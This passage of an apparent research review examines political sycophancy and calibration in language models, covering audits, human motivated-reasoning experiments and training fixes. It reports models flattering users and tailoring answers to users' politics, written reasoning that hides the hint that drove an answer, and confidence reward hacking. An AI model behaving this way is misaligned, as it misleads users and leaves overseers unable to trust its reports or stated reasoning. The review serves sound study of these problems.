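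A larger effect appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI said it had trained the model too heavily on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of other reward models that kept sycophancy in check. Earlier training stages can already produce sycophancy, and preference training therefore seems to amplify it by an amount that depends on the reward.

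### Telling the model who is asking

If models adapt to the user, the left lean measured by many questionnaires may partly depend on who appears to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested this with 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. They used two political quizzes and a large set of American poll questions, and changed only the sentence before each question. One version was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," and another replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat".

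On the 500 poll questions that most divided the parties, the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans 70–77% of the time when the prompt gave no identity. The conservative sentence cut this share by 28 to 62 percentage points, to 14–43%, while the progressive one raised it to 85–93%. Törnberg and Schimmel also measured the distance between a model's answers and each party's. By this measure, the average rightward shift (0.081) was about eight times the average leftward shift (0.010).

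The models may have moved less to the left because they had less room to do so. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans choose option A, and a model already chooses A. Its distance from the Democrats is 0.3, since it would have to move 30% of its answers to B to match them. No single answer would bring it closer, so a progressive user can't shift it to the left, but a conservative user can still shift it to B.

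The shares of Democrat-like answers suggest that this ceiling matters a lot. Using the middle of each range, the share rises from about 74% to 89% when the person asking is progressive and falls to about 29% when the person is conservative. In log-odds, which account for the limited room near 100%, these shifts are about 1.1 and 1.9, so the rightward shift is less than twice the leftward one. The ratio of 8 is also unstable because the leftward shift in distance from the Democrats is so small. That shift disappeared when Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs.

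They accept that a ceiling is a natural explanation, but argue against the idea that training has made models resist conservative users. Their evidence is that the models with the strongest left lean moved furthest to the right (a correlation of 0.80). This evidence is weaker than it appears, because there are only six models and a model that starts further left must move further to reach the same position.

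### Who does the model think is asking?

Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. When the person stated no identity, the models named the answer that Democrats prefer 75% of the time. This rose to 87% when the person identified as a progressive and fell to 19% when the person identified as a conservative. When asked to describe a person who had stated no identity, the models nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel infer that the models' usual left lean is partly an attempt to please an imagined academic with left-wing views.

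Other results from the same study make this doubtful. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models placed the imagined researcher at 3.9, near the centre. Introducing the user as "an ordinary American answering a survey" or a retiree moved the answers less than a tenth as far to the right as introducing a conservative Republican did. If the models leaned left mainly to please an academic, replacing the academic with a retiree should have made more difference. The models also gave their own answer in the same reply as their guess about what the user wanted, so the guess may have been based on the answer they rated best.

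*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that when ChatGPT had no information about a user, its answers most resembled those it gave to users with left-leaning opinions. This could mean that ChatGPT tailors its answers to a left-leaning user by default, or that it has a left-leaning bias of its own and adapts only when there are signs that a user is conservative.

The conservative sentence may also have worked partly as an instruction, since a model could interpret "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative Republican's view. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed but don't think it explains the whole effect. A fairer test would state the user's politics in a separate sentence and then ask what the evidence shows.

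Most of the questions ask for opinions, so even the largest shift isn't necessarily a factual error. If a model agrees with the quiz item "The rich are too highly taxed" when the user is conservative and disagrees when the user is progressive, its answers are inconsistent, but neither is factually false. The study shows that models can adapt their answers to a user's politics, but it doesn't establish that they change factual claims in the same way.

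### A user's identity and a user's opinion

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a user's political identity from that of the user's opinion in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They gave 13 models a short, balanced news item on each of 450 policy dilemmas and asked for an opinion. Some prompts added a profile of the user's political group, some added a left-wing or right-wing comment by the user on the news, and some added both. Three language models, two of them among the 13 tested, scored each response from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

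The table shows how much further right a model's response was for right-wing users or comments than for left-wing ones.

| Model | Identity only | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi adapted strongly to the user's identity but moved away from the user's stated opinion, while the other two models responded more to opinions. A test that used only stated opinions would therefore miss much of Kimi's sycophancy. Across the 13 models, those that adapted most to identity tended to adapt least to opinion (rank correlation −0.76). Identity and opinion together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. Assigning the model a political persona changed its starting position but hardly affected how far a user could move it.

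These dilemmas concern policy rather than fact, but one measure comes closer to factual accuracy. The judges marked responses that presented one side's facts or arguments and left out the other's, which can mislead the user about the balance of evidence even if every statement is true. They marked 9% of responses with no information about the user, 20% with an identity, 28% with an opinion and 39% with both.

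### Which facts does each person get?

In *Consistency AI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give different people different facts. They asked 19 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as vaccines and crime, and repeated the request for 100 invented people with different ages, jobs and backgrounds. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were for each pair of people. Average similarity was 0.866 out of a maximum of 1, ranging from 0.787 for the job market to 0.895 for the leaders of the G7 countries.

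This test measures whether a model gives different people the same facts, not whether those facts are true. A model that gave everyone the same falsehood would score perfectly, and so could one whose developer had trained it to be consistent. A model that gave a nurse and a lorry driver accurate facts about their own occupations would lose points, which may help to explain the low score for the job market. Responses also vary by chance, so researchers would need to know how similar they are when the same person asks twice before attributing the differences to the users. The invented people differed in background rather than in stated politics, so the scores don't show whether models give conservatives and progressives different facts.

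In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) asked language models yes-or-no questions, including factual ones on politically charged subjects such as climate change. They placed each question after one of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots, then measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Two models, from the Llama and Qwen families, gave answers closer to a conservative worldview after conversations with older people and closer to a liberal one after conversations with younger people. The users had not necessarily revealed their politics, so the models may have inferred them from age or style. But older and younger people may also discuss different subjects, which could itself affect the answers. The study tested the consistency of answers, not their accuracy, so the results don't show which group received less accurate answers.

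Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, varied the user's politics in 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. All six systems adapted to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On abortion, OpenAI's system agreed with users on both sides, and xAI's Grok accommodated only conservatives. On climate change, where there is ample scientific evidence, five systems held the same position for every user, while Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most.

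This is reassuring about well-established facts, but preference training shifts uncertain answers more easily. A model that gives everyone the same answer on climate change could still change its estimate of the job losses from a minimum wage to suit the person asking.

Outside politics, a user's opinion can reduce a model's accuracy. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants on trivia questions and questions about common misconceptions, adding a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure. Accuracy fell for all five, by up to 27% for Llama 2. GPT-4 was the most resistant.

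Information about the user can have a similar effect even when the user doesn't suggest an answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users, most of which called for correction or caution. Adding a paragraph about the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A paragraph about a different person had little effect. The messages covered facts, moral questions and users' views of themselves, so the average doesn't apply specifically to political facts. The result suggests that a chatbot that remembers its users could be more sycophantic than the same model tested without that memory.

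A model may also reject one side's false claims more often than the other's. Lachenmaier and colleagues found that a GPT model was especially likely to reject false assumptions about the far-right AfD, even when its knowledge of the relevant facts was limited. Those rejections were correct, but a tendency that doesn't depend on knowledge could also lead the model to reject true claims.

No published study seems to report how accuracy or confidence on contested empirical claims changes with the user's stated politics. Such a study would need the kind of identities that Timoneda used, a set of claims with known answers, and the model's probability for each claim.

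### Separating the model's lean from its guess about the user

Even when an evaluator tells the model nothing about the user, the model may infer who is asking and answer accordingly. It can draw on cues such as a multiple-choice format, which suggests a researcher, or a politically loaded word, which suggests someone who would use it. When Jakob and colleagues replaced neutral words with loaded ones, they may therefore also have changed what the model inferred about the user.

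A simple equation shows how this can distort a test of calibration:

error = L + S × x

L is the model's fixed lean (negative values favour the left), S is the strength of its sycophancy, and x is the user's politics as the model perceives them, from −1 for a progressive to +1 for a conservative. The purely sycophantic model in the first table has L = 0 and S = 0.10. If it assumes that an unidentified user is moderately progressive (x = −0.5), its error is −0.05, and it gives a confidence of 0.55 to claims that are true 60% of the time. The evaluator would report a small left lean that the model doesn't have and miss the errors of 0.10 that it makes with committed users on both sides.

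The same problem affects comparisons of a model before and after tuning. A base model completing a bare statement may have no user to agree with, whereas a tuned model in a chat does. If tuning raised S from 0 to 0.10 and left L unchanged, the tuned model would still appear to have moved 0.05 to the left. A researcher might attribute that shift to the raters' politics when the raters had only rewarded agreement.

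An evaluator can separate these effects by asking each question with a conservative user, with a progressive user and with no stated identity. Suppose the model's average confidence is 0.70, 0.50 and 0.55 respectively, and the share of true claims is 0.60. The average for the two identified users is also 0.60, so L is zero. Half the difference between them is 0.10, which is S. Confidence with no stated identity is 0.05 below their average, so x is −0.05/0.10, or −0.5. For probabilities near 0 or 1, the evaluator should compare log-odds instead, because confidence has little room to move near those limits and the model could seem to adapt to only one side.

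This calculation assumes that the two identities are equally strong cues, which is hard to guarantee. In six of the 13 models that Fu and colleagues tested, the most right-wing identity moved the response less far to the right than a slightly milder one. If the conservative identity has less effect than the progressive one, the average will show a left lean even when L is zero. Testing several identities of different strengths on each side would reveal this imbalance.

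The evaluator also needs to know whether the model is reacting to the user's politics or to any description of the user. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests whether models favour the user's country in international conflicts, includes a neutral user for this purpose. It also hides the user's identity from the model that judges the responses, so that the identity can't influence the judgments. For contested empirical claims, the evaluator could describe some users by an irrelevant detail, such as a favourite sport, and calculate calibration separately for each kind of user.

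## Is this motivated reasoning?

Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people judge evidence by whether it supports a conclusion they want rather than by its quality. A chatbot that leans towards one side's facts, or towards the user's, can make the same mistakes, but they may have a different cause. The cause matters because a model that starts from a slanted estimate but weighs evidence fairly will move towards the truth as a user supplies more evidence, while one that discounts unwelcome evidence may stay wrong however much the user supplies.

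### Two kinds of goal

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguished between accuracy goals and directional goals. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it turns out to be. Experimenters often create this goal by telling people they will have to justify their judgements to others. People then rely less on stereotypes and first impressions. In some of these experiments, the warning worked only if people heard it before they saw the evidence, which suggests that it changed how they took in the evidence.

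People with a directional goal want a particular answer. Kunda proposed that the goal affects which memories and rules of inference come to mind. Someone who wants to believe they will do well at university may recall more past successes than failures, and then judge their prospects reasonably from that one-sided sample. They feel objective because they don't notice how the sample was chosen. But they still need a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and strong contrary evidence often forces them to accept a conclusion they dislike.

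### Skin cream and gun control

The best-known political experiment on this subject comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They gave 1,111 American adults a small table of invented results and asked what it showed. For some people, the table was about whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns had affected crime. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, give the numbers:

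| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Cities with a ban did better: crime fell in 25% of them (75 of 298), compared with 16% of cities without one (21 of 128). It is easy to reach the opposite answer by looking only at the top row, where crime rose in 223 cities and fell in 75, or only at the first column, where crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and 107 without. Other people saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the ban appeared to increase crime. Two more versions presented the numbers as a trial of a skin cream for rashes.

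59% of people got the problem wrong. On the skin cream version, Democrats and Republicans did about equally well, and people with better mathematical skills did better. On the gun ban version, people were more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated this advantage at 25 percentage points for people who had answered three of nine questions correctly on a numeracy test, and 45 points for those who had answered seven correctly. They argued that numerate people accepted a shortcut when it gave a welcome answer and did the full calculation when it didn't.

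The study became famous for finding a larger gap among numerate people, which implied that better reasoning makes political disagreement worse. That finding was also the less certain result, since the 20-point difference had a margin of error of 16 points.

Later studies have mostly failed to reproduce the motivated numeracy effect. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found motivated reasoning in general but no larger effect among numerate people. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues) reported a similar result from asking 746 people about immigration. Kahan objected to Ballarini and Sloman's study in an email reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018). He argued that their sample differed too much from his in size and in its range of numeracy and ideology for the study to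 count as a replication.

That objection doesn't apply to *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), which tested 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as the original study. One of the original study's authors had confirmed that the sample would be representative enough. Each person saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. People were right 9.3 percentage points more often when the correct answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped equally whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the gap was 19 points among less numerate people and 2 points among more numerate ones, the reverse of the original pattern, although the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

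People therefore seem to misread unwelcome figures moderately more often than welcome ones, but there is little reason to think that skilled reasoners are more prone to this. So the human evidence also gives no particular reason to expect more capable models to be more partisan.

### Disagreement without motivation

Even the moderate effect may have an explanation other than motive. According to Kunda, critics in the 1970s pointed out that people might reach self-serving conclusions simply because their existing beliefs made those conclusions more plausible. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, apply a similar criticism to two common kinds of political experiment. In one, researchers describe the same study as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, as Kahan and colleagues did. In the other, they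 attribute the same information to a friendly or a hostile party. Both change more than the person's motives, because a welcome conclusion is usually one the person already thought likely, and people may have honest reasons to consider their own party more reliable.

A calculation shows how much prior beliefs alone can explain. Suppose two economists agree that 20% of minimum wage studies are flawed and produce a random result, while the other 80% get the right answer. One economist puts the chance that minimum wages reduce employment at 90%, and the other puts it at 10%. Both then read a study that finds job losses.

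The first economist gave this result a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Flawed studies account for 0.10 of that, so the chance that this study is flawed is 0.10/0.82, or 12%. The second gave the result a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18, so the chance of a flaw is 0.10/0.18, or 56%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, though an observer would see each economist trusting the study that suits them. The result also raises the second economist's estimate of the chance of job losses from 10% to 50%.

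James Druckman and Mary McGrath made a related argument in 2019 about climate change, that people who all want accurate beliefs can still draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they disagree about which sources are credible. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) cites their work and that of Tappin and colleagues, and concludes that earlier studies don't justify claims that partisan motivated reasoning is pervasive or inevitable.

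Prior beliefs should matter less when people only have to say what a table shows, but they can still affect how carefully someone checks their arithmetic. Kahan and colleagues found signs of this. People of average politics and numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the table showed a gun ban increasing crime, perhaps because many people on both sides expected a ban to fail.

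Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the influence of prior belief from that of political identity. People were 6.1 points more likely to be right when the answer matched their prior belief, and a further 8.1 points more likely when it suited their political identity. This is good evidence that something besides prior belief is involved, although if prior belief was measured only roughly, some of its influence would be attributed to identity. By contrast, in Yu and Opfer's test of 1,000 adults, numeracy widened the gap between people with different prior attitudes to gun control, but not the gap between people with different political identities.

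### What people say and what they believe

A wrong answer may also misrepresent what a person believes. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock and colleagues asked Americans factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans usually give different answers, and paid some of them small sums for being right. The payments shrank the gap between the parties by more than half, and it shrank further when people could also earn money by admitting they didn't know. The payments can't have taught anyone the facts, so many people must have been supporting their party with answers they doubted or had no basis for.

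The same distinction applies to a tuned model, whose answer probabilities may not match its best estimate. Huang and colleagues found that after tuning had made a model's output overconfident, its internal activity could still help separate right answers from wrong ones. A political slant could likewise affect what a model writes without affecting the information it has about the evidence. Evaluators can't pay a model, but they can ask it for the same estimate in several ways, such as a direct answer, a forecast and a summary of the evidence for a neutral reader. A slant that appears in only one of these is more like cheering for a party than holding a mistaken belief.

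### What a model would have to show

A language model may not want anything, so its "desired" conclusion has to mean the one its training rewarded. For preference training to have caused motivated reasoning, the model would have to treat equally good evidence differently because of the conclusion it supports, not because of a prior belief. It would also have to do this more after preference training than before.

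Log-odds make the second requirement precise. Under Bayes' rule,

log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before + ln(strength of the evidence)

where the strength is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance to the claim that a certain minimum wage rise won't reduce employment. A supporting study of strength 4 should raise this to 90%. An equally strong opposing study should divide the odds by 4 and lower it to 37%. The fall is larger than the rise in percentage points, but the two shifts in log-odds are equal, so the model is treating the studies alike. If the opposing study lowered the estimate only to 60%, the model would have divided the odds by about 1.6 instead of 4, which would be a sign of motivated reasoning.

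Preference training can favour one side without producing that sign. Suppose the reward adds 1 to the log-odds of the claim about employment, whatever evidence the prompt contains. Before the model reads any study, its estimate is then 86% instead of 70%, and the opposing study lowers it to 61%.

| Model | Before the opposing study | After it | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 70% | 37% | 4 |
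| Discounts unwelcome evidence | 70% | 60% | 1.6 |
| Rewarded for the claim | 86% | 61% | 4 |

The last two models give almost the same final answers, but one mishandles the evidence, while the other weighs it properly from a biased prior. An evaluator who looked only at the final answers would confuse the two. The simplest way raters could slant a model is therefore closer to changing its prior than to teaching it motivated reasoning. The result would be different if raters also rewarded answers that found fault with unwelcome studies, because the model could then learn to discount such studies in general.

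As in the example of the two economists, a model with a strong prior could reasonably suspect that a surprising study is flawed. Evaluators can limit this problem by stating how reliable the evidence is, or by asking only what a table shows. They could give a model Kahan and colleagues' tables, with both sets of column headings, before and after preference training. They would also need the skin-cream version, to check whether the training had simply changed how well the model reads tables.

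### Models in human experiments

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political experiments with ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Alibaba. The paper calls these "base" models, meaning only that they were not assigned a persona. All ten had been tuned, so the study can't show what preference training changed.

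The original experiments had 8,558 participants in total, and each one tried to make people reason towards either an accurate answer or their party's answer:

- In a study of an American energy law, some people learned that they would have to justify their party affiliation, and they moved closer to their party's position. Others learned that they would have to justify their opinion, which made no difference.
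- A study of fracking and carbon nanotubes presented scientific information as politicised, which reduced support for the technologies. Warnings and corrections restored it.
- A study of oil drilling and the DREAM Act, an immigration bill, told some people that the parties were deeply divided. Only those people followed their party in judging the policies and the arguments.
- A study of tax cuts and a student bill varied party endorsements, polarisation and whether the policy would affect the participant personally.

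Pate and colleagues gave the models the same texts and questions, then measured how closely the pattern of the models' answers across conditions matched the pattern of human answers. Where the original results were split by party, they used the Democrats' answers, because most models lean left. In 18 of the 40 combinations of model and experiment, the model left too many questions unanswered for a comparison. Only three of the other 22 showed a statistically significant positive correlation with the human answers, and none of these correlations was strong. No model matched people consistently. Asking models for reasons, or giving them the original participants' demographic details, didn't change this conclusion in the cases Pate and colleagues tried.

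A mismatch with people doesn't prove that the models were even-handed. A model without a persona has no party affiliation to justify, so that instruction had little to influence. Each comparison also used only 12 to 26 conditions, which is few for detecting a moderate correlation. And the experiments mainly measured support for policies, so the results could have missed a model misjudging facts in one side's favour.

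One result does concern how models use evidence. In two of the experiments, people and models also rated the strength of the arguments on each side. People's average support for a policy followed their ratings closely across conditions, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. The models' opinions followed their ratings less closely, with correlations from 0.19 to 0.77. Fixed opinions could cause these weaker correlations, but so could inconsistent ratings.

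### Models told to be partisans

The results are quite different when researchers give models a political identity. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2025), Saloni Dash and colleagues assigned eight personas, covering four political and demographic attributes, to eight models. The models had to tell true headlines from false ones and interpret tables like those of Kahan and colleagues. Personas reduced the models' ability to tell true headlines from false ones by up to 9%. On gun control, models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited the persona. At that maximum, a model that was right half the time when the answer didn't suit its persona would be right 95% of the time when it did. Typical effects were smaller. Prompts intended to remove the bias mostly failed.

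These errors meet the first requirement, because the evidence was equally good whichever side it favoured. But the models were told to play partisans, and a convincing portrayal may include a partisan's mistakes. The original experiment has also been public since 2013, so the models may have reproduced results from their training data. The errors therefore show that models can imitate motivated reasoning when given a political persona, which is a problem for anyone who assigns one, but they don't show that models reason this way without a persona.

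Base models, which are trained only to predict text, can also imitate partisans. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) had base models write long, interview-style life stories and then answer surveys as the people in them. They chose base models because they considered tuned models too uniform in outlook. With these life stories, the models came close to reproducing how much more favourably American partisans rate their own party than the other one. The study measured feelings about parties rather than how people interpret evidence, but it shows that a model can learn to portray partisan bias from ordinary text, before any preference training.

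### Answers chosen before the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model has already reached its answer, this text may be an after-the-fact justification, much like those Kunda described in people. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) examined three small tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families for signs of this.

The researchers asked the model each multiple-choice question with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's supposed opinion, an answer placed in the model's own earlier turn, or a tag in the prompt marking one option as correct. They called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer, and studied cases where its written reasoning didn't mention the hint. They then trained probes to recognise these cases from the model's internal activity.

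The probes could partly predict a switch before the model had written any reasoning, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82 (0.5 is chance). At that stage, they distinguished switches from cases in which the model would have chosen the hinted answer anyway about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the whole text. Once the reasoning was complete, the probes did better than GPT-5 nano.

In one test of the Qwen model, a probe could also identify the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. The model seemed to return to the hint as it approached its answer, but it never mentioned the hint.

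This is good evidence that written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer. It is weaker evidence that the answer was fixed in advance, because the probes made many mistakes and may have been detecting uncertainty. A model is more likely to follow a hint when it is uncertain, and that uncertainty could be detectable internally before it starts to write. Following an expert's opinion can also be sensible, so "motivated" here means that an unacknowledged hint influenced the answer, whether or not the influence was reasonable.

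Mirtaheri and Belkin took their questions from general tests of knowledge, algebra, science and common sense, and did not select them for political content. Tam did use a probe on political text, but it measured partisan tone, not whether a model had chosen an answer before reasoning about it. A political version of Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment could use contested empirical claims and replace the hint with the user's party. Comparing models at different stages of training would then show whether preference training makes models more likely to be influenced by the user's party without acknowledging it. Mirtaheri and Belkin cite work by Nikolaus Howe and Micah Carroll on motivated reasoning caused by reinforcement learning, which makes such an effect plausible, but their own experiment doesn't test for it.

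### How far the analogy goes

Preference training most closely resembles motivated reasoning in its incentives, which can favor approval over accuracy. Kahan and colleagues argue that partisan reasoning can be rational for an individual. One voter's mistake about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but a voter who disagrees with friends and colleagues can lose their trust. Preference training can create a similar imbalance. A model loses little reward for a false claim that raters can't check, and it may lose more for a true one that they dislike.

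Sycophancy resembles motivated reasoning more closely than a fixed political lean does. Researchers can assign the user's politics at random and keep everything else the same, so a different prior can't explain a change in the model's answer. The model must be responding to the user's apparent wishes, or treating the user's identity as evidence or an instruction. But it may have changed its answer without changing its assessment of the evidence, like the people who answered differently once Bullock and colleagues paid them.

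When a model has a fixed lean, such as the open models' tendency to err towards the pro-intervention view in economics, "motivated reasoning" so far describes only the model's output. A slanted prior learned from text, or a constant reward for one side's answers, would produce the same errors. None of these experiments gave a model without a persona equally strong evidence for and against a contested claim, both before and after preference training.

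## Can training keep models calibrated on contested claims?

If models become overconfident because of what training rewards, developers could change the reward. Researchers have tried this at several stages of training, and have also tried correcting a model's probabilities after training. Most of their tests use exam questions, trivia, mathematics or forecasts, so the evidence that these methods would help on contested empirical claims is mostly indirect.

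### Softening the training targets

In ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the training target gives the next word of the example a probability of 1 and every other word 0, so the penalty keeps falling as the model approaches certainty. Label smoothing takes a small share of the target, such as 10%, and spreads it evenly over all the possible words. If "yes" and "no" were the only possibilities, the target for the example's answer would be 0.95, and the penalty would rise if the model gave that answer a higher probability.

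*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) compares several base models tuned with and without 10% label smoothing. The table shows their MMLU results after SFT on the Tülu 3 examples.

| Model | ECE, ordinary SFT | ECE, with smoothing | Accuracy, ordinary and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.096 | 0.028 | 60.0% and 60.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.050 | 0.012 | 65.1% and 64.6% |
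| Gemma 2 2B | 0.341 | 0.020 | 53.3% and 53.1% |

Smoothing helped less with Llama 3 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. Huang, Lu and Zeng argue that a small model with a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probability as much, which leaves less overconfidence to remove. They tested the models straight after SFT, so the results don't show whether the benefit would last through preference training.

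Label smoothing also treats both political sides' claims alike. Suppose a model trained with ordinary SFT would give left-pleasing claims an average confidence of 0.74 and right-pleasing claims 0.52, when 60% and 55% of them are true. With two possible answers and 10% smoothing, a confidence of p becomes 0.9p + 0.05, so the averages become 0.716 and 0.518. The gap between the two sides' errors (average confidence minus the share of claims that are true) shrinks only from 0.17 to about 0.15.

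### Rewarding honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule is one on which a forecaster can expect the best score by reporting an honest probability. The Brier score has this property. If a claim has a probability p of being true and the model reports a confidence of c, the average penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

If a model reports confidence c in a claim that has probability p of being true, its expected squared-error penalty is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The model can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when c equals p. If p is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5 or 0.9, and 0.30 for reporting certainty that the claim is true.

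This reward can favor wrong answers when the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. An answer with a 70% chance of being right receives an average penalty of at least 0.21, while an obviously wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero receives none. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and shows that it can occur on practical datasets.

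*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) removes the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers by adding one point for a correct answer. If the model honestly reports its chance p of being right, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The same addition doesn't work with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero the model could earn with a deliberately wrong answer.

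On questions that require facts from several passages, a Qwen base model with 7 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers. With the combined reward, the ECE was 0.03 and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% instead of 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the average ECE was 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.21 with the combined reward. The AUROC of stated confidence on those sets was 0.68 with the combined reward and 0.50 after ordinary reinforcement learning. The combined reward therefore made the model better at recognising its errors, whereas PPO-M and PPO-C mostly lowered confidence.

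None of these question sets is political, and the method depends on an answer key. Suppose 60% of a group of left-pleasing claims are true, but the key marks 80% of them as true because it relies on a one-sided set of studies. The reward would then train the model to report 80% confidence in these claims. The model would appear perfectly calibrated against the key but would be overconfident by 20 percentage points.

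### Training on events

Forecasting questions reduce disputes over the correct answer, because an event settles each question. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions, along with news headlines from before each forecast date. The reward was the negative Brier score.

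One version drifted towards extreme forecasts, with 39.3% below 10% or above 90% and many at exactly 0% or 100%. The likely cause was GRPO, which samples several forecasts for each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose an event is 95% likely, and the model samples forecasts of 0.95 and 1. If the event happens, the forecast of 1 scores better by 0.0025. If it doesn't, the forecast of 1 scores worse by 0.0975. The rare large loss outweighs the frequent small gains, so 0.95 gets the better Brier score on average. But dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equally large, so training favours 1, which scores better 19 times out of 20. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, although the model sometimes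 wrote gibberish.

Their most accurate system averaged seven forecasts from a model trained on a further 100,000 computer-generated questions. Its Brier score was 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training, and its ECE was 0.062, compared with 0.089. Polymarket's prices scored better on both measures, at 0.151 and 0.043.

A later paper, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), compared several proper scoring rules on 8,041 questions about politics, geopolitics, economics and other news. Training GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI had already tuned, lowered its ECE from 0.110 to 0.057 with the Brier reward and to 0.043 with the logarithmic one.

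The model may have improved partly by learning how often such events happen. The events occurred in 27.0% of the training questions and 28.5% of the test questions, and the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the original. With the Brier reward, the model's ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones improved much less than its calibration, with AUROC rising only from 0.725 to 0.751. The benefit might be smaller on questions with a different base rate.

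Training on forecasts also doesn't directly teach a model about cause and effect. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that better calibration from forecasting carried over to other kinds of test, so some benefit on causal claims is plausible. But a single outcome is a noisy training signal, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model based on it can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises what happened.

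### Correcting the finished model

Developers can also adjust a model's probabilities after training, without changing the model itself. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the log-odds of every answer by the same number. Dividing by 1.5, for example, turns a confidence of 90% into 81%. Like label smoothing, this reduces overconfidence in general but treats both sides' claims the same way.

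In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) built a calibrator, a small Llama model that corrects another model's forecasts. It takes the question as well as the forecast, and produces a corrected probability with an estimate of how uncertain that probability is. They trained it on outcomes and human forecasts, and 6,163 of their 11,355 questions concerned politics and governance. Its forecasts were generally more accurate and better calibrated than those from the usual corrections or from models trained specifically for forecasting.

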